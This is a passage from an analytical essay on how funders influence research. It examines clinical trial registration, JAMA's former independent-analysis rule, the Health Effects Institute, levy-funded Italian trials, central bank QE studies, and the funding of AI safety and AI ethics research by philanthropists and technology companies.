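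Sponsors who register trials on time also tend to post results. Decker and Ottaviani's figures imply that results were available for about 55% of the trials registered on time and 30% of those registered late. Part of this gap may reflect older trials that were not required to register on time or post results. Because the two practices overlap, researchers who compare registered trials with others can easily attribute the benefits of reporting to registration. Oostrom's data have a similar overlap. When she looked only at published trials, the difference between registered and unregistered ones was no longer significant even at the 10% level.

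Letters from the FDA have prompted some sponsors to post missing results. TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results* describes two hand-picked cases in which the threat of a fine was enough to get results posted. Acceleron had published the results of a trial of an abandoned cancer drug behind a journal's paywall in 2019, but did not add them to ClinicalTrials.gov until the FDA threatened a fine in 2021. Ocugen, whose trial of a dry-eye drug had failed on its primary outcomes, posted the results within the 30 days that the FDA gave it in 2022.

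Sponsors also seem to do better at completing studies and making the results public when the FDA has asked for a particular study. When the agency approves a drug, it often requires the company to investigate remaining questions, or accepts a promise to do so. RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (2026) reports that companies completed such studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs, and that the vast majority of the results became public. The rate may be high partly because the FDA knows which of these studies to expect, but companies that have just won approval also have a strong reason to stay on good terms with the agency.

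A regulator that looks for missing results may not notice when an article reports the wrong ones. Public registers made it possible to see the undeclared changes that Goldacre and colleagues found, but the journals had not acted on them before publication.

In March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to 2,200 sponsors on the same day, so it will be hard to tell how many of the results posted afterward would have been posted anyway. Writing to a random half of the sponsors first and to the rest a few months later would have been a much better test of whether checking on sponsors improves reporting, because the difference in posting between the two groups would have measured the effect of the letter.

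## Rules that separate the sponsor from the analysis

Registration puts a trial's planned outcomes on record, but the sponsor's staff can still analyse the data. In July 2005 *JAMA*, the American Medical Association's journal, stopped accepting company-sponsored trials that only the sponsor's statisticians had analysed. It kept the rule for eight years, and no major journal outside the association adopted it.

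### What JAMA required

Fontanarosa and DeAngelis, in *Publication of Clinical Trials in JAMA*, an editorial from January 2008, explained what had to happen if only company employees had analysed a trial:

1. A statistician at a medical school, academic medical centre or government research institute, independent of the sponsor, took on the work under that institution's oversight.
2. The statistician read the trial's plan and judged whether the planned analysis was appropriate.
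3. The statistician received all the raw data and analysed them independently.
4. The article reported the results of this analysis instead of the company's.

The trial's authors had to find the statistician themselves, much as Gujarat's factories hired their own auditors. Catherine DeAngelis, then *JAMA*'s editor, relied on the university to keep the statistician honest. She told O'Reilly (2010, *JAMA urges journals to toughen data review*) that if anyone questioned an analysis, the editor could ask the statistician's dean to investigate.

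The rule protected little besides the analysis. One company trial in *JAMA* compared a new antibiotic, tedizolid, with an older one, linezolid. Trius, which made tedizolid, conducted the trial and wrote the article, and a BMJ blog post reported no sign of independent academic input except the reanalysis for *JAMA*. Trius therefore still controlled the research question, the choice of comparator drug and the wording of the article.

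### Where the company trials went

*JAMA Published Fewer Industry-Funded Studies after Introducing a Requirement for Independent Statistical Analysis* (Wager, Mhaskar and colleagues, 2010) counted the randomised trials in three journals for three years before the rule and three years after. It classed a trial as industry-linked if a company had provided money or supplies.

| Journal | All trials, before and after | Industry-linked trials, before and after | Industry-linked share |
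|---|---|---|---|
| *JAMA* | 178, then 133 | 107, then 63 | 60%, then 47% |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 258, then 276 | 155, then 196 | 60%, then 71% |
| *The Lancet* | 199, then 210 | 106, then 129 | 53%, then 61% |

Industry-linked trials account for nearly all of *JAMA*'s decline, since the number of other trials it published barely changed (71, then 70). Across the three journals, the number of industry-linked trials rose slightly, from 368 to 388, as we would expect if companies had sent their trials elsewhere. According to HuffPost, DeAngelis said that some companies were insisting that their academic researchers avoid *JAMA*. One team withdrew its study and published it in another journal.

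The details fit this account less well. Of the 44 trials that *JAMA* lost, 34 had joint funding or had received only drugs or equipment from a company. Academics usually analyse such trials, so the rule should hardly have affected them. Perhaps companies were avoiding *JAMA* altogether, or its editors had begun to reject more of these trials. Wager and colleagues asked for acceptance rates by funding source, but *JAMA* said none were available. The editors had written in 2008 that submissions of randomised trials were still rising every year, so a boycott may not explain the whole drop.

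If the trials did move, *JAMA*'s readers saw fewer company analyses, but doctors who read several journals were no better protected than before.

### The case against the rule

Rothman and Evans (2005), in *Extra scrutiny for industry funded trials*, called the rule unfair and absurd. They asked readers to imagine a journal that set extra requirements for authors from outside western Europe and North America because fraud was supposedly more common among them. They also asked who would count as an academic, and whether a statistician paid by a company could stay independent. If other journals copied the rule, they expected a "thriving cottage industry" of academics who would vet company analyses for a fee.

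The comparison with nationality is weak because a company's sales can depend on whether a drug works, while an author's country gives them no such stake. The worry about academics for hire is more serious, because the rule let a company choose a statistician with a reputation for leniency.

Their best argument is that companies mostly get the results they want by choosing questions that favour their products, and reanalysing the data can't change the question. In a second piece, *More on JAMA's policy on industry sponsored studies* (2006), Rothman and Evans asked which of the known scandals an academic statistician would have prevented. The International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology's *Statement on JAMA Guidelines for Authors* (2005) similarly objected that the rule left companies free to select, present and interpret the findings. The society wanted every author, whoever funded the trial,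 to give reviewers its protocol and analysis plan.

But an academic statistician might have prevented some of the known cases. The joint article on two desvenlafaxine trials and the 2001 article on Study 329 both departed from the planned analysis, and a statistician with the plan and the data could have caught either change.

Reanalysis doesn't always settle a dispute. In 2010, DeAngelis urged other journals to adopt the rule, following a US Senate report on GlaxoSmithKline's diabetes drug Avandia. Internal documents had raised questions about whether an interim report on the drug's heart risks misrepresented the results. GlaxoSmithKline replied that a London university had already independently verified its analyses.

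### Why JAMA dropped it

Howard Bauchner, who succeeded DeAngelis, ended the requirement in June 2013. He wrote that over the previous two years the extra analyses "generally did not result in meaningful changes in the study results". He also thought that better reporting standards and more open data had made the rule unnecessary. Policy & Medicine's *JAMA drops requirement for independent statistical analysis for industry funded trials* (2013) reports that *JAMA* still asked for each trial's protocol and analysis plan, required authors to justify any changes to them, and kept the right to request the full data. The article, which was hostile to the rule, presented the decision as proof that company science is of very high quality.

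If *JAMA*'s statisticians find nothing to change, the editor still can't tell whether the rule has improved research. Suppose companies have 100 trials ready for a leading journal, and in 10 of them the favourable result depends on an analysis that an outside statistician would reject. If the companies correct those 10 analyses before submitting them, the rule will have fixed every faulty analysis. If they send the 10 trials to other journals instead, the rule will have achieved nothing for medicine. *JAMA*'s statisticians would find nothing to change in either case.

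The second argument for independent analysis is that it deters dishonesty. A review of how trial statisticians work, *Factors influencing the statistical planning, design, conduct, analysis and reporting of trials*, cites the view that independent analysis "creates a strong incentive for honest behaviour". This is plausible, but there is no evidence on whether *JAMA*'s rule had this effect.

No study has measured whether the rule reduced bias. Wager and colleagues counted trials but did not assess their quality, and Bauchner was describing his experience as an editor. *JAMA* could have learned a lot about the rule's effect by having each company deposit its own results before the independent statistician started, then publishing the differences between the two analyses.

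Bauchner's other reason looks weaker in hindsight. *JAMA* kept collecting protocols and analysis plans, but two years later Goldacre and colleagues found undeclared outcomes in its articles, so collecting these documents didn't ensure that articles followed them.

Such a rule was also hard for a single journal to enforce. Harlan Krumholz, a Yale cardiologist, said that *JAMA* had put itself at a competitive disadvantage "without a marginal gain" (Gever, 2013, *JAMA Eases Stance on Trials from Industry*). He wanted all the journals to act together, as they had on trial registration.

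Some researchers still report an independent analysis, but the label doesn't guarantee that an outsider did the analysis. In a random sample of 190 drug trials published in 2013, 17 reported one, and only 7 of those met *JAMA*'s definition, which requires an academic statistician and access to the full data. The independent statistician led the analysis in 8 trials, and in others only checked the company's work or gave advice.

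### What academic authors control

*JAMA* still preferred that academics analyse company trials when it dropped the rule. But an academic can be named on an article without having controlled the data. The Scientist's *Industry partners extensively involved in trials they fund* describes a survey of 80 academics who had led such trials. Only a third said academics alone had the final say on the design. In about half of the trials, company staff or hired research firms analysed the data without the academics' input.

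These figures come from people willing to answer a survey, so they may not represent all company trials. Trial plans show more reliably what a company was entitled to do. Gøtzsche and colleagues (2006) examined the plans for 44 company-initiated trials that Danish ethics committees had approved in the mid-1990s. Forty of the plans restricted the researchers' right to publish. In 22 of those 40, the company owned the data, the article needed the company's approval, or both. None of the published articles mentioned the restrictions.

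An outside steering committee doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Sponsors’ participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* notes that many company trials have one, although the company may still own the data and the academics may have financial ties to the company. A contract that guarantees the right to publish protects researchers much less if they have seen only the tables the sponsor sent them. They also need the raw data, and enough time and statistical help to use them.

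### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) in Boston keeps its sponsors out of much more than the analysis. A 1977 amendment to US air pollution law required vehicle makers to test the health effects of their emissions. Relations between the industry and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) were poor, and each side produced what Greenbaum calls "dueling, defensive science" in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (2022). In 1980 the two sides set up HEI as a non-profit that both would pay for. By 1986, 24 vehicle and engine makers sponsored it, according to GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986).

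Greenbaum, who was then HEI's president, and the institute's own *HEI's Research and Review Processes* describe who decides what:

| Stage | Who decides | The sponsors' part |
|---|---|---|
| Board of directors | The EPA's head and the main industry sponsors agree on the members | Approval |
| Expert committees | The board appoints them | None |
| Five-year research plan | The Research Committee sets priorities after consulting widely | Advice on what to study |
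| Choice of studies | An outside panel reviews applications, the Research Committee selects, and the board gives final approval | None |
| Oversight | The Research Committee and staff monitor progress | None |
| Evaluation | A separate Review Committee assesses the final report | None |
| Publication | HEI publishes every report, with the Review Committee's commentary | None |

The two committees are separate because people who chose a study and guided it for years have a reason to defend it. Researchers may publish in journals, but they must also give HEI a full report of every analysis they ran, which makes it harder to drop an inconvenient result. The institute takes no position on policy, partly because readers might otherwise suspect that later findings were tailored to fit its position.

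The sponsors still influence which questions are studied, and that choice is the hardest stage to check afterwards. They also control the money. EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) records a grant of $25 million for 2015 to 2020, and an institute that must renew its funding every five years can't ignore what its sponsors want to know.

HEI's main protection may be that its sponsors, the EPA and carmakers, want different things. A finding that exhaust is more harmful than expected strengthens the EPA's case for regulation and raises the carmakers' costs. Neither could easily sway the institute without the other noticing. The Center for Indoor Air Research also had a board, but only the tobacco industry funded it. An institute with HEI's rules but only carmakers as sponsors might not stay independent for long.

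Most of this account comes from HEI itself. The arrangement has lasted through more than 390 projects, but nobody has compared their results with those of similar studies under other sponsors, so its effect on bias is unknown.

### Reanalysing the Six Cities study

HEI's reputation was most useful in a dispute over somebody else's research. *An association between air pollution and mortality in six U.S. cities*, a Harvard study published in 1993, followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. After adjustment for smoking and other risks, the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted (confidence interval 8% to 47%). Strict limits on fine particles would be costly for industry, and much of the case for them depended on this study and a larger one from the American Cancer Society.

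The EPA, industry and Congress all called for an independent reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities and American Cancer Society studies. The Health Effects Institute gave a team led by Daniel Krewski access to the data from both. According to the institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society Study*, the team first audited a sample of the original records and tried to reproduce the published numbers. It then tested whether the findings held up under other statistical models.

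The auditors found that the Harvard researchers had left out some follow-up time. Restoring it added 928 person-years and 14 deaths but barely changed the estimates. The auditors reproduced nearly all of the original numbers, including the 26% figure.

The reanalysis largely answered the charge that the Harvard group had mishandled its data. It didn't prove that particles caused the deaths, because it used the same cities and people as the original study. The mishandling charge suited companies that opposed regulation, and such companies can also misuse data access. The diesel industry repeatedly demanded the raw data from an independent study of exhaust and cancer, which critics saw as an attempt to delay regulation. A reanalysis is harder to dismiss when both sides help fund it than when either side hires the reanalyst.

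### Medtronic's bone-growth data

Krumholz thought it best to share data so that others could check the findings, and he led a Yale project that did so. Medtronic sold Infuse, a protein that makes bone grow and helps surgeons fuse vertebrae. In 2011 Carragee and colleagues reported that 13 company-funded articles covering 780 patients had described no complications from the protein. Carragee's group used FDA documents and other data to estimate that 10% to 50% of patients had complications, depending on the operation.

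Medtronic then gave Yale $2.5 million and its data on individual patients. Yale chose a team at the University of York and another at Oregon Health & Science University to analyse the data separately. Medtronic had no control over their conclusions, which both teams published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2013.

The York team (Simmonds and colleagues) found that Infuse made successful fusion more likely but reduced pain only slightly compared with a bone graft. The Oregon team (Fu and colleagues) found no proven clinical advantage over a graft and concluded that the early articles had misrepresented Infuse's benefits and harms. The York team estimated that cancer was about twice as common with Infuse, though the range of uncertainty included no difference, while the Oregon team estimated that the risk was more than three times as high after two years. Both estimates were based on few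 cases.

Giving the data to two teams let readers see which conclusions depended on the analysts' judgement. Neither team found support for the early claims that the product was nearly harmless. But Medtronic had designed the trials and decided which harms to record, so later analysts couldn't recover complications that nobody had written down. The company also agreed to the outside analysis only after the product had become controversial. The project is good evidence that outside analysis can correct a particular record, but it can't show how often other companies' data would need correcting.

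### Trials paid for by a levy

Rodwin (2012), in *Independent Clinical Trials to Test Drugs*, warns that a drug company can bias the outside researchers it finances or manages as well as its own staff. One solution is to take the company's money without letting it commission the trial. Italy has done this since 2005. Drug companies must pay 5% of what they spend promoting drugs to doctors into a public fund, and the Italian Medicines Agency uses part of it for independent research. The agency chooses the topics, and researchers from public and non-profit institutions compete for the grants.

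This protects the choice of question as well as the analysis. For example, the fund supported the Short-HER trial, which tested whether women with early breast cancer could take the drug trastuzumab for nine weeks instead of a year. The manufacturer had little reason to pay for a trial that might sharply cut its sales.

The trial followed 1,254 women. After five years, 85% of those on the nine-week course were alive without a recurrence, compared with 88% on the longer course. The short course caused far fewer heart problems, but the researchers could not rule out that it was less effective by more than the margin they had set in advance. A public health system would have saved money if nine weeks had been enough, so the main result didn't favor the funder.

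One trial can't show that levy-funded research is less biased in general. That would require comparing levy-funded and company-funded trials of the same drugs, as Oostrom did for trials with different sponsors. Under the levy, companies also still control the trials that win approval for their drugs. Doctors may have been prescribing a drug for years before an independent team can test it against a better comparator or at a lower dose.

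## Philanthropic, government and other mission-driven funders

Charities and governments can want a particular answer even though they have no drugs to sell. A campaign group, for instance, can raise money more easily if the danger it warns about is real. It is harder to tell whether these funders get the answers they prefer than whether companies do, because researchers mostly use the studies these funders pay for as the benchmark for judging company-funded ones.

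### Heart trials with company and non-profit money

In 2006 Paul Ridker and Jose Torres of Harvard Medical School compared 349 consecutive randomised heart trials that *JAMA*, *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published from 2000 to 2005. They counted government agencies as non-profit funders. According to Scientific American's *Can the Source of Funding for Medical Research Affect the Results?*, 49% of the trials with only non-profit funding favoured the newer treatment, compared with 67% of those with only for-profit funding. MDedge's *Industry-Funded CV Trials* adds the jointly funded trials and separates drugs from devices:

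| Trials favouring the newer treatment | Non-profit funding | Joint funding | For-profit funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heart trials | 49% | 56% | 67% |
| Drugs | 39% | 54% | 65% |
| Devices | 50% | 69% | 82% |

The risk ratio for all the trials is about 1.4 (interval roughly 1.1 to 1.7), close to Cochrane's estimates for drugs and devices in general. The device figures are less reliable because they come from only 38 trials.

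Ridker and Torres saw "minimal" evidence of publication bias, because 41% of the trials had found no significant difference or favoured the existing treatment. This figure shows that leading journals accept disappointing results, but it doesn't show how many such results companies never submitted.

*Impact of Funding Source on Clinical Trial Results Including Cardiovascular Outcome Trials* (2015) reduced this problem by taking trials from ClinicalTrials.gov instead of from journals. It compared 226 late-stage trials sponsored by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, with the latest 226 sponsored by industry. The odds of a favourable result were 3.90 times as high in the industry trials (interval 2.6 to 6.0). If half of the NIH trials were favourable, about 80% of the industry trials would be, or 1.6 times as many. Journals' choices about what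 to print therefore don't fully explain the gap. But the comparison could include only trials with available data, and sponsors leave many results off the register.

Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado found a smaller gap in later heart trials, published from 2013 to 2015. Patients' odds of doing well on the new treatment were 1.83 times the control group's in trials with for-profit funding and 1.56 times in trials with non-profit funding. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference between funders could be due to chance.

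None of these comparisons shows how often unbiased trials would have favoured the newer treatment. In the trials Ridker and Torres studied, the gap between companies and non-profits is 18 percentage points whatever the unbiased figure was. If it was 40%, company trials favoured the newer treatment too often by 27 points and non-profit trials by 9. If it was 55%, company trials favoured it too often by 12 points and non-profit trials too rarely by 6.

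The near-even split in the non-profit trials doesn't show that they were neutral. Researchers are supposed to run a trial only if they are unsure which treatment is better, but these figures count a tie against the newer treatment, so even perfectly fair trials needn't favour it half the time. Kaplan and Irvin also found that the success rate in large, publicly funded US heart trials fell steeply after 2000, which makes it a poor fixed standard. Non-profit trials are a useful comparison group because their funders have different interests from companies, even if those funders have biases of their own.

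### Central banks judging their own policies

Central banks are a clearer case of funders with a preferred answer, because they employ economists who study whether the banks' own policies work. One such policy is quantitative easing, in which a central bank creates money to buy bonds, mainly government ones, from banks and other investors. The purchases are meant to lower long-term interest rates and so encourage borrowing and spending.

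*Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) compared papers on quantitative easing by central bank researchers with those by academic economists. The central bank papers reported larger effects on output and inflation, and their effects on output were more significant, both statistically and economically. Their abstracts also used more positive language.

Two of the other findings suggest how this could happen. Central bank researchers who reported larger effects on output had better careers, and a survey of the banks found that management was substantially involved in producing research. A company can stop a university scientist's next grant if it dislikes the results, but a central bank also decides whether its economists get promoted. If ambitious researchers can see which results are welcome, the bank can influence their findings without asking for a particular result.

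The career finding has more innocent explanations too. For example, banks may promote people who work on their most important policies, and those people may be the ones who find large effects. Central bank economists may also understand the bond purchases better than outsiders do. Academics, like the non-profit heart trials, are not a neutral comparison group, because a paper that finds fault with a famous policy may attract more attention than one that finds it worked. If both groups were estimating the same thing, at least one was wrong on average, but we can't tell which from the comparison.

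The economists Martin Weale and Tomasz Wieladek re-examined the result in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, and Fabo and colleagues defended it in a 2023 follow-up subtitled *Robust Evidence*. The European Central Bank had issued the original paper in its working paper series, so at least one central bank was willing to publish an awkward finding about central banks.

### Distortion in a good cause

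Researchers can also distort evidence without pressure from an employer. In *White Hat Bias*, Cope and Allison (2009) gave this name to distortion that serves ends people may see as righteous. They looked for it in research on whether sugary drinks cause obesity and whether breastfeeding prevents it.

In *Do Scientists Mislead?*, Lusk describes Cope and Allison's test for sugary drinks. They took two studies that found a statistically significant effect on some measures of weight but not others, and read later papers that cited those studies. A study might find, for example, that fewer children became overweight when they drank less soda, but that their average weight didn't change significantly. A later author who mentions only the first result would be citing a real finding and still misleading readers.

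Less than a third of the later papers described the overall findings accurately, and more than two-thirds exaggerated them, according to the American Beverage Association's *Top obesity researcher charges bias in beverage and breastfeeding articles*. The association represents soft-drink makers, so it had good reason to publicise the result. Careless citation could explain some of the mistakes, but it should produce errors in both directions, and these figures mean that few papers could have understated the effect.

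The test covers citations of only two drink studies, and it doesn't compare authors by funder. It shows that a field can lean towards a conclusion that its members think will help people, but not whether funding from charities or public agencies made the lean worse.

### Whether beliefs count as conflicts of interest

Some nutrition researchers think critics of industry funding apply a double standard. *The impact of investigator bias in nutrition research* argues that the field recognises manipulation in favour of industry but ignores similar bias among researchers without industry ties. *Is There an Academic Bias against Low-Energy Sweeteners?* argues that academics gain little from agreeing with food companies, and risk stigma and exclusion from expert committees if they work with these companies. It describes its explanation of why researchers might be biased against sweeteners as "pure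 guesswork".

Many journals have accepted part of this argument. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (Bero and Grundy, 2016) cites a survey which found that 57% of core clinical journals required authors to disclose at least one kind of non-financial conflict.

Bero and Grundy think it is a mistake to treat non-financial interests as conflicts of interest. They argue that substantial evidence shows financial conflicts bias research at every stage, and that focusing on personal beliefs and intellectual commitments diverts attention from money. They want stricter rules for financial conflicts than disclosure alone, and a separate approach to other interests that ensures fair representation and accountability. In *Not All Influences on Science Are Conflicts of Interest* (2018), they replied to the epidemiologist Sandro Galea, who had proposed a typology of non-financial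 conflicts, that the label had become "ethical shorthand" for a variety of different issues.

Financial interests and beliefs do call for different remedies. A researcher can return a company's money but can't drop an opinion on request. A committee that excluded everyone with an opinion would have few experts left, so it makes more sense to include people who disagree. But this doesn't answer the critics' other point, that beliefs can distort research too. Cope and Allison's result suggests that they can, whatever the problem is called.

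The distinction also becomes harder to apply when a funder holds the belief. A charity may sincerely think a danger is serious and gain nothing from saying so. But a researcher whose salary depends on the charity's next grant also has a financial interest in agreeing with it.

### Who pays for AI safety research

AI safety research, which studies how to prevent advanced AI from causing serious harm, depends heavily on funders with strong beliefs about the danger. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that federal agencies have limited interest in funding this work, so most organisations in the field turn to donors who worry about the risks. These donors very often have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with a given amount of money.

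One of the largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. That total includes animal welfare and global health, the largest area of the couple's giving, so it can't be used to work out Coefficient's share of AI safety funding.

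Coefficient Giving states its view of the problem openly. Its call for new AI safety projects, *Project Tailwind*, begins, "The world is not ready for transformative AI." According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, the call offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, with more for exceptional cases. In Forbes India's *Change agents*, Tuna compares AI to nuclear energy. She says accidents led the United States to regulate nuclear power almost out of existence, and that more thoughtful regulation earlier might have prevented this. She thinks managing AI's risks will take coordination between companies and between countries.

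Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is another major donor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is associated with him, looks for projects that support humanity's long-term survival, and its recent rounds have focused on AI, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428*. Smaller funders also choose their subjects in advance. The Astralis Foundation, working with Macroscopic Ventures, is offering about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe. Its *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* says AI is more likely to be safe if a wider range of democracies shapes it, so applicants know the funder's answer to one of the main questions before they begin.

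Much larger sums may follow. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, went public in 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. It plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that valuation, into a charitable fund. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, or about $112 billion. WFTV reports that many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until the following spring, and nobody yet knows how much will go to AI safety. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects his organisation to grow but not to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role".

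### Donors' stakes in AI companies

Some of these donors have also owned stakes in companies whose risks they pay people to study. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, when it raised $124 million. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved the stake into a non-profit so that any large return would go to philanthropy and, as Tuna told Forbes India, to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". The stake was worth an estimated $500 million that November. Their foundation also gave $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit in 2017, but neither they nor the foundation owns a stake in OpenAI.

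Moving the shares was a real safeguard because it removed Tuna and Moskovitz's chance to profit personally. But they still have a financial interest, since if a $500 million stake tripled in value, the causes they support would have another $1 billion. The couple have not disclosed which non-profit received the shares, so outsiders can't check who controls them.

There are personal ties too. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* also reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence team combined.

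In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks what would happen to the field if AI companies lost most of their value. He suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have a lot of money invested in AI, although he gives no figures. One commenter replied that a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth much less if AI had stalled. That may be right about the amount of money needed, but grantees whose income rises with AI share prices still have a reason to avoid work that might lower those prices.

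Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, makes a similar complaint, calling independent scrutiny of AI "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". One of her examples is Redwood Research, a non-profit funded by Coefficient that OpenAI brought in to investigate its own agents. But donors' shareholdings and stated fears give them conflicting motives, since a warning that AI is dangerous could hurt the companies whose shares they hold.

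### Shared views and the range of questions

Critics more often charge that funders with similar views will pay for research on only a narrow range of questions. Transformer describes a field where young researchers can train, find funding and publish their own work without leaving its "ideological island". The economist Robert Reich makes a broader objection in *"Charitable Giving" Isn't What You Think*. He argues that because donors deduct their gifts from taxable income, the very rich can replace public priorities with their own.

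Shared views among funders hurt unusual proposals most. Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a widely feared AI risk is exaggerated, and each of five funders has a 20% chance of liking the idea. If the funders judge independently, there is a 67% chance that at least one will like it. If they always agree, the chance is only 20%. For a conventional proposal that each funder has an 80% chance of liking, the chance falls only from nearly 100% to 80%.

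Limited time can add to the problem. Zvi (2025) recommended grants in the 2024 and 2025 rounds of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, which combines his findings from both rounds, he writes that he couldn't seriously investigate every promising application, even after working well beyond the required hours, and that "substantial reliance on heuristics was inevitable". A reviewer in a hurry will probably find it easier to trust familiar people and ideas.

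The best reply is that few others would pay for this research. If these donors withdrew, government agencies might not replace them, and more of the research would take place inside AI companies, which have a stronger commercial interest in the results. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff there combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects researchers were willing to start. A non-profit whose donor is worried about AI risk may well offer more freedom than that. This is an argument for keeping the money, but the donors could still give it to people with a wider range of views.

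Funders also explain their choices in public and sometimes pay their critics. Zvi publishes his reasons for recommending organisations, and Astralis lists what it won't fund. Outsiders can therefore see some of the decisions about what to study that a drug company would normally keep private, although this doesn't fill the gaps those decisions leave in the research. Coefficient is the main funder of Transformer, which disclosed this in its article on Anthropic's donors and also published the criticism of the field's insularity. This is good evidence that Coefficient tolerates some criticism, but weaker evidence that it would fund years of research designed to show that its main fears are mistaken.

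### How the two kinds of funder influence research

Companies and mission-driven funders can both influence any stage of a study, but they usually have different opportunities:

| Stage | Commercial sponsor | Mission-driven funder |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Studies its own product | Asks for work on the problem it worries about |
| Choice of researcher | Favours methods that suit the product | Favours people who share its view of the problem |
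| Design and analysis | Often uses its own staff | Usually leaves these to the grantee |
| Publication | May own the data or have to approve the paper | Usually has less to gain from blocking a paper |
| Wording | May help write the article | Grantees may exaggerate out of conviction, or to please the funder |

A mission-driven funder therefore influences research mainly by choosing the questions and the grantees. Central banks are an exception because they employ the researchers and so can influence every stage of the work. A charity could also write a contract as restrictive as Coca-Cola's, so knowing the type of funder doesn't replace reading the contract.

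Because of this difference, trial registration and independent statistical analysis would do little about a charity that funds only like-minded people. Selecting such people can bias a field even if all of them are honest, as in Holman and Bruner's model. Funding from donors who disagree with one another would address the problem more directly.

The case that philanthropy has biased AI safety research rests on funders' statements, personal ties and individual examples, which can't establish a funding effect. Comparing the conclusions of studies with different funders would be a start, but it would miss proposals that nobody funded. A funder could help by giving outside researchers its rejected applications, with names removed, so they could check whether sceptical proposals were rejected more often than others that independent reviewers had rated equally good.

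## Technology company funding of academic AI ethics and policy research

Technology companies pay many of the university researchers who study how AI and social media affect society. Several studies have counted these payments and other ties, but hardly any have checked whether researchers with ties reach different conclusions from those without.

### Company ties at four universities

Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, looked for company funding in the computer science departments of MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They searched what 267 research professors had published online about their careers for grants or awards from 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They then widened the search to doctoral fellowships, internships, consulting and other jobs. They counted a professor as working on AI ethics if he or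 she had published at least one paper on the subject between January 2015 and April 2020.

| Professors | Company grant or award, where known | Any company tie, where known | Any company tie, share of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) | 47% |
| AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) | 56% |
| AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) | 65% |

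The 97% excludes 16 ethics researchers who had published too little about their careers to judge, and a single internship decades earlier was enough to count. The true share of ethics researchers with a company grant could be between 39%, if none of those 16 had received one, and 71%, if all of them had.

Ethics researchers were no more likely than AI researchers in general to have received a company grant, so the figures aren't evidence that companies singled out ethicists. A simpler explanation is that companies fund AI research widely, and ethicists in the same departments get a share. Abdalla and Abdalla concede that the universities they studied are elite ones, where money and computing power are concentrated, so the results don't apply to academics in general.

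Company ties were also common elsewhere in academic discussion of AI ethics. Of 17 commentaries on AI and society in *Nature* and *Science*, 10 had at least one author with a past or present financial tie to a company. At NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, all but one of the ethics workshops from 2015 to 2019 had an organiser who worked, or had recently worked, at a large technology company, and the remaining workshop featured the heads of AI at four big banks.

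### How far the tobacco comparison holds

The title of Abdalla and Abdalla's paper, "The Grey Hoodie Project," alludes to Project Whitecoat, in which Philip Morris looked for European scientists with no tobacco ties who might testify against rules on secondhand smoke. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that technology companies' funding, like the tobacco industry's, can improve a company's image, influence universities, steer researchers' questions and help it identify sympathetic academics.

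They chose the comparison with tobacco partly to provoke. Early academic readers had insisted that peer review would protect them, but took the problem more seriously after the comparison triggered a "negative gut reaction". This may attract attention, but a gut reaction isn't evidence that technology companies behave like tobacco companies.

Cigarettes are lethal, so a paper that cleared them of harm was probably wrong. But a translation tool or a recommendation algorithm can help some people and hurt others, and Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm. A favourable finding about such a product may well be true, which makes bias harder to recognise and makes it easier for a company to mislead with accurate research. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) lists papers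 by Meta's researchers on how Facebook helps people grieve, live longer and vote. These findings could all be correct and still give readers too favourable an impression of Facebook.

The evidence of intent is also much weaker than it is for tobacco companies, whose own memos show why they paid for particular research. Abdalla and Abdalla had no such documents and say they can't prove that technology companies mean to influence academics. They do cite a former Google policy employee who described deliberately using a professor to influence policy, although Google had denied that policy goals drove its academic collaborations. More recently, four Meta employees gave Congress documents to support their claim that the company had deleted evidence of risks to children. Meta says any deletions were meant to protect minors' privacy. These documents concern Meta's internal research, so they are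 weak evidence about grants to universities.

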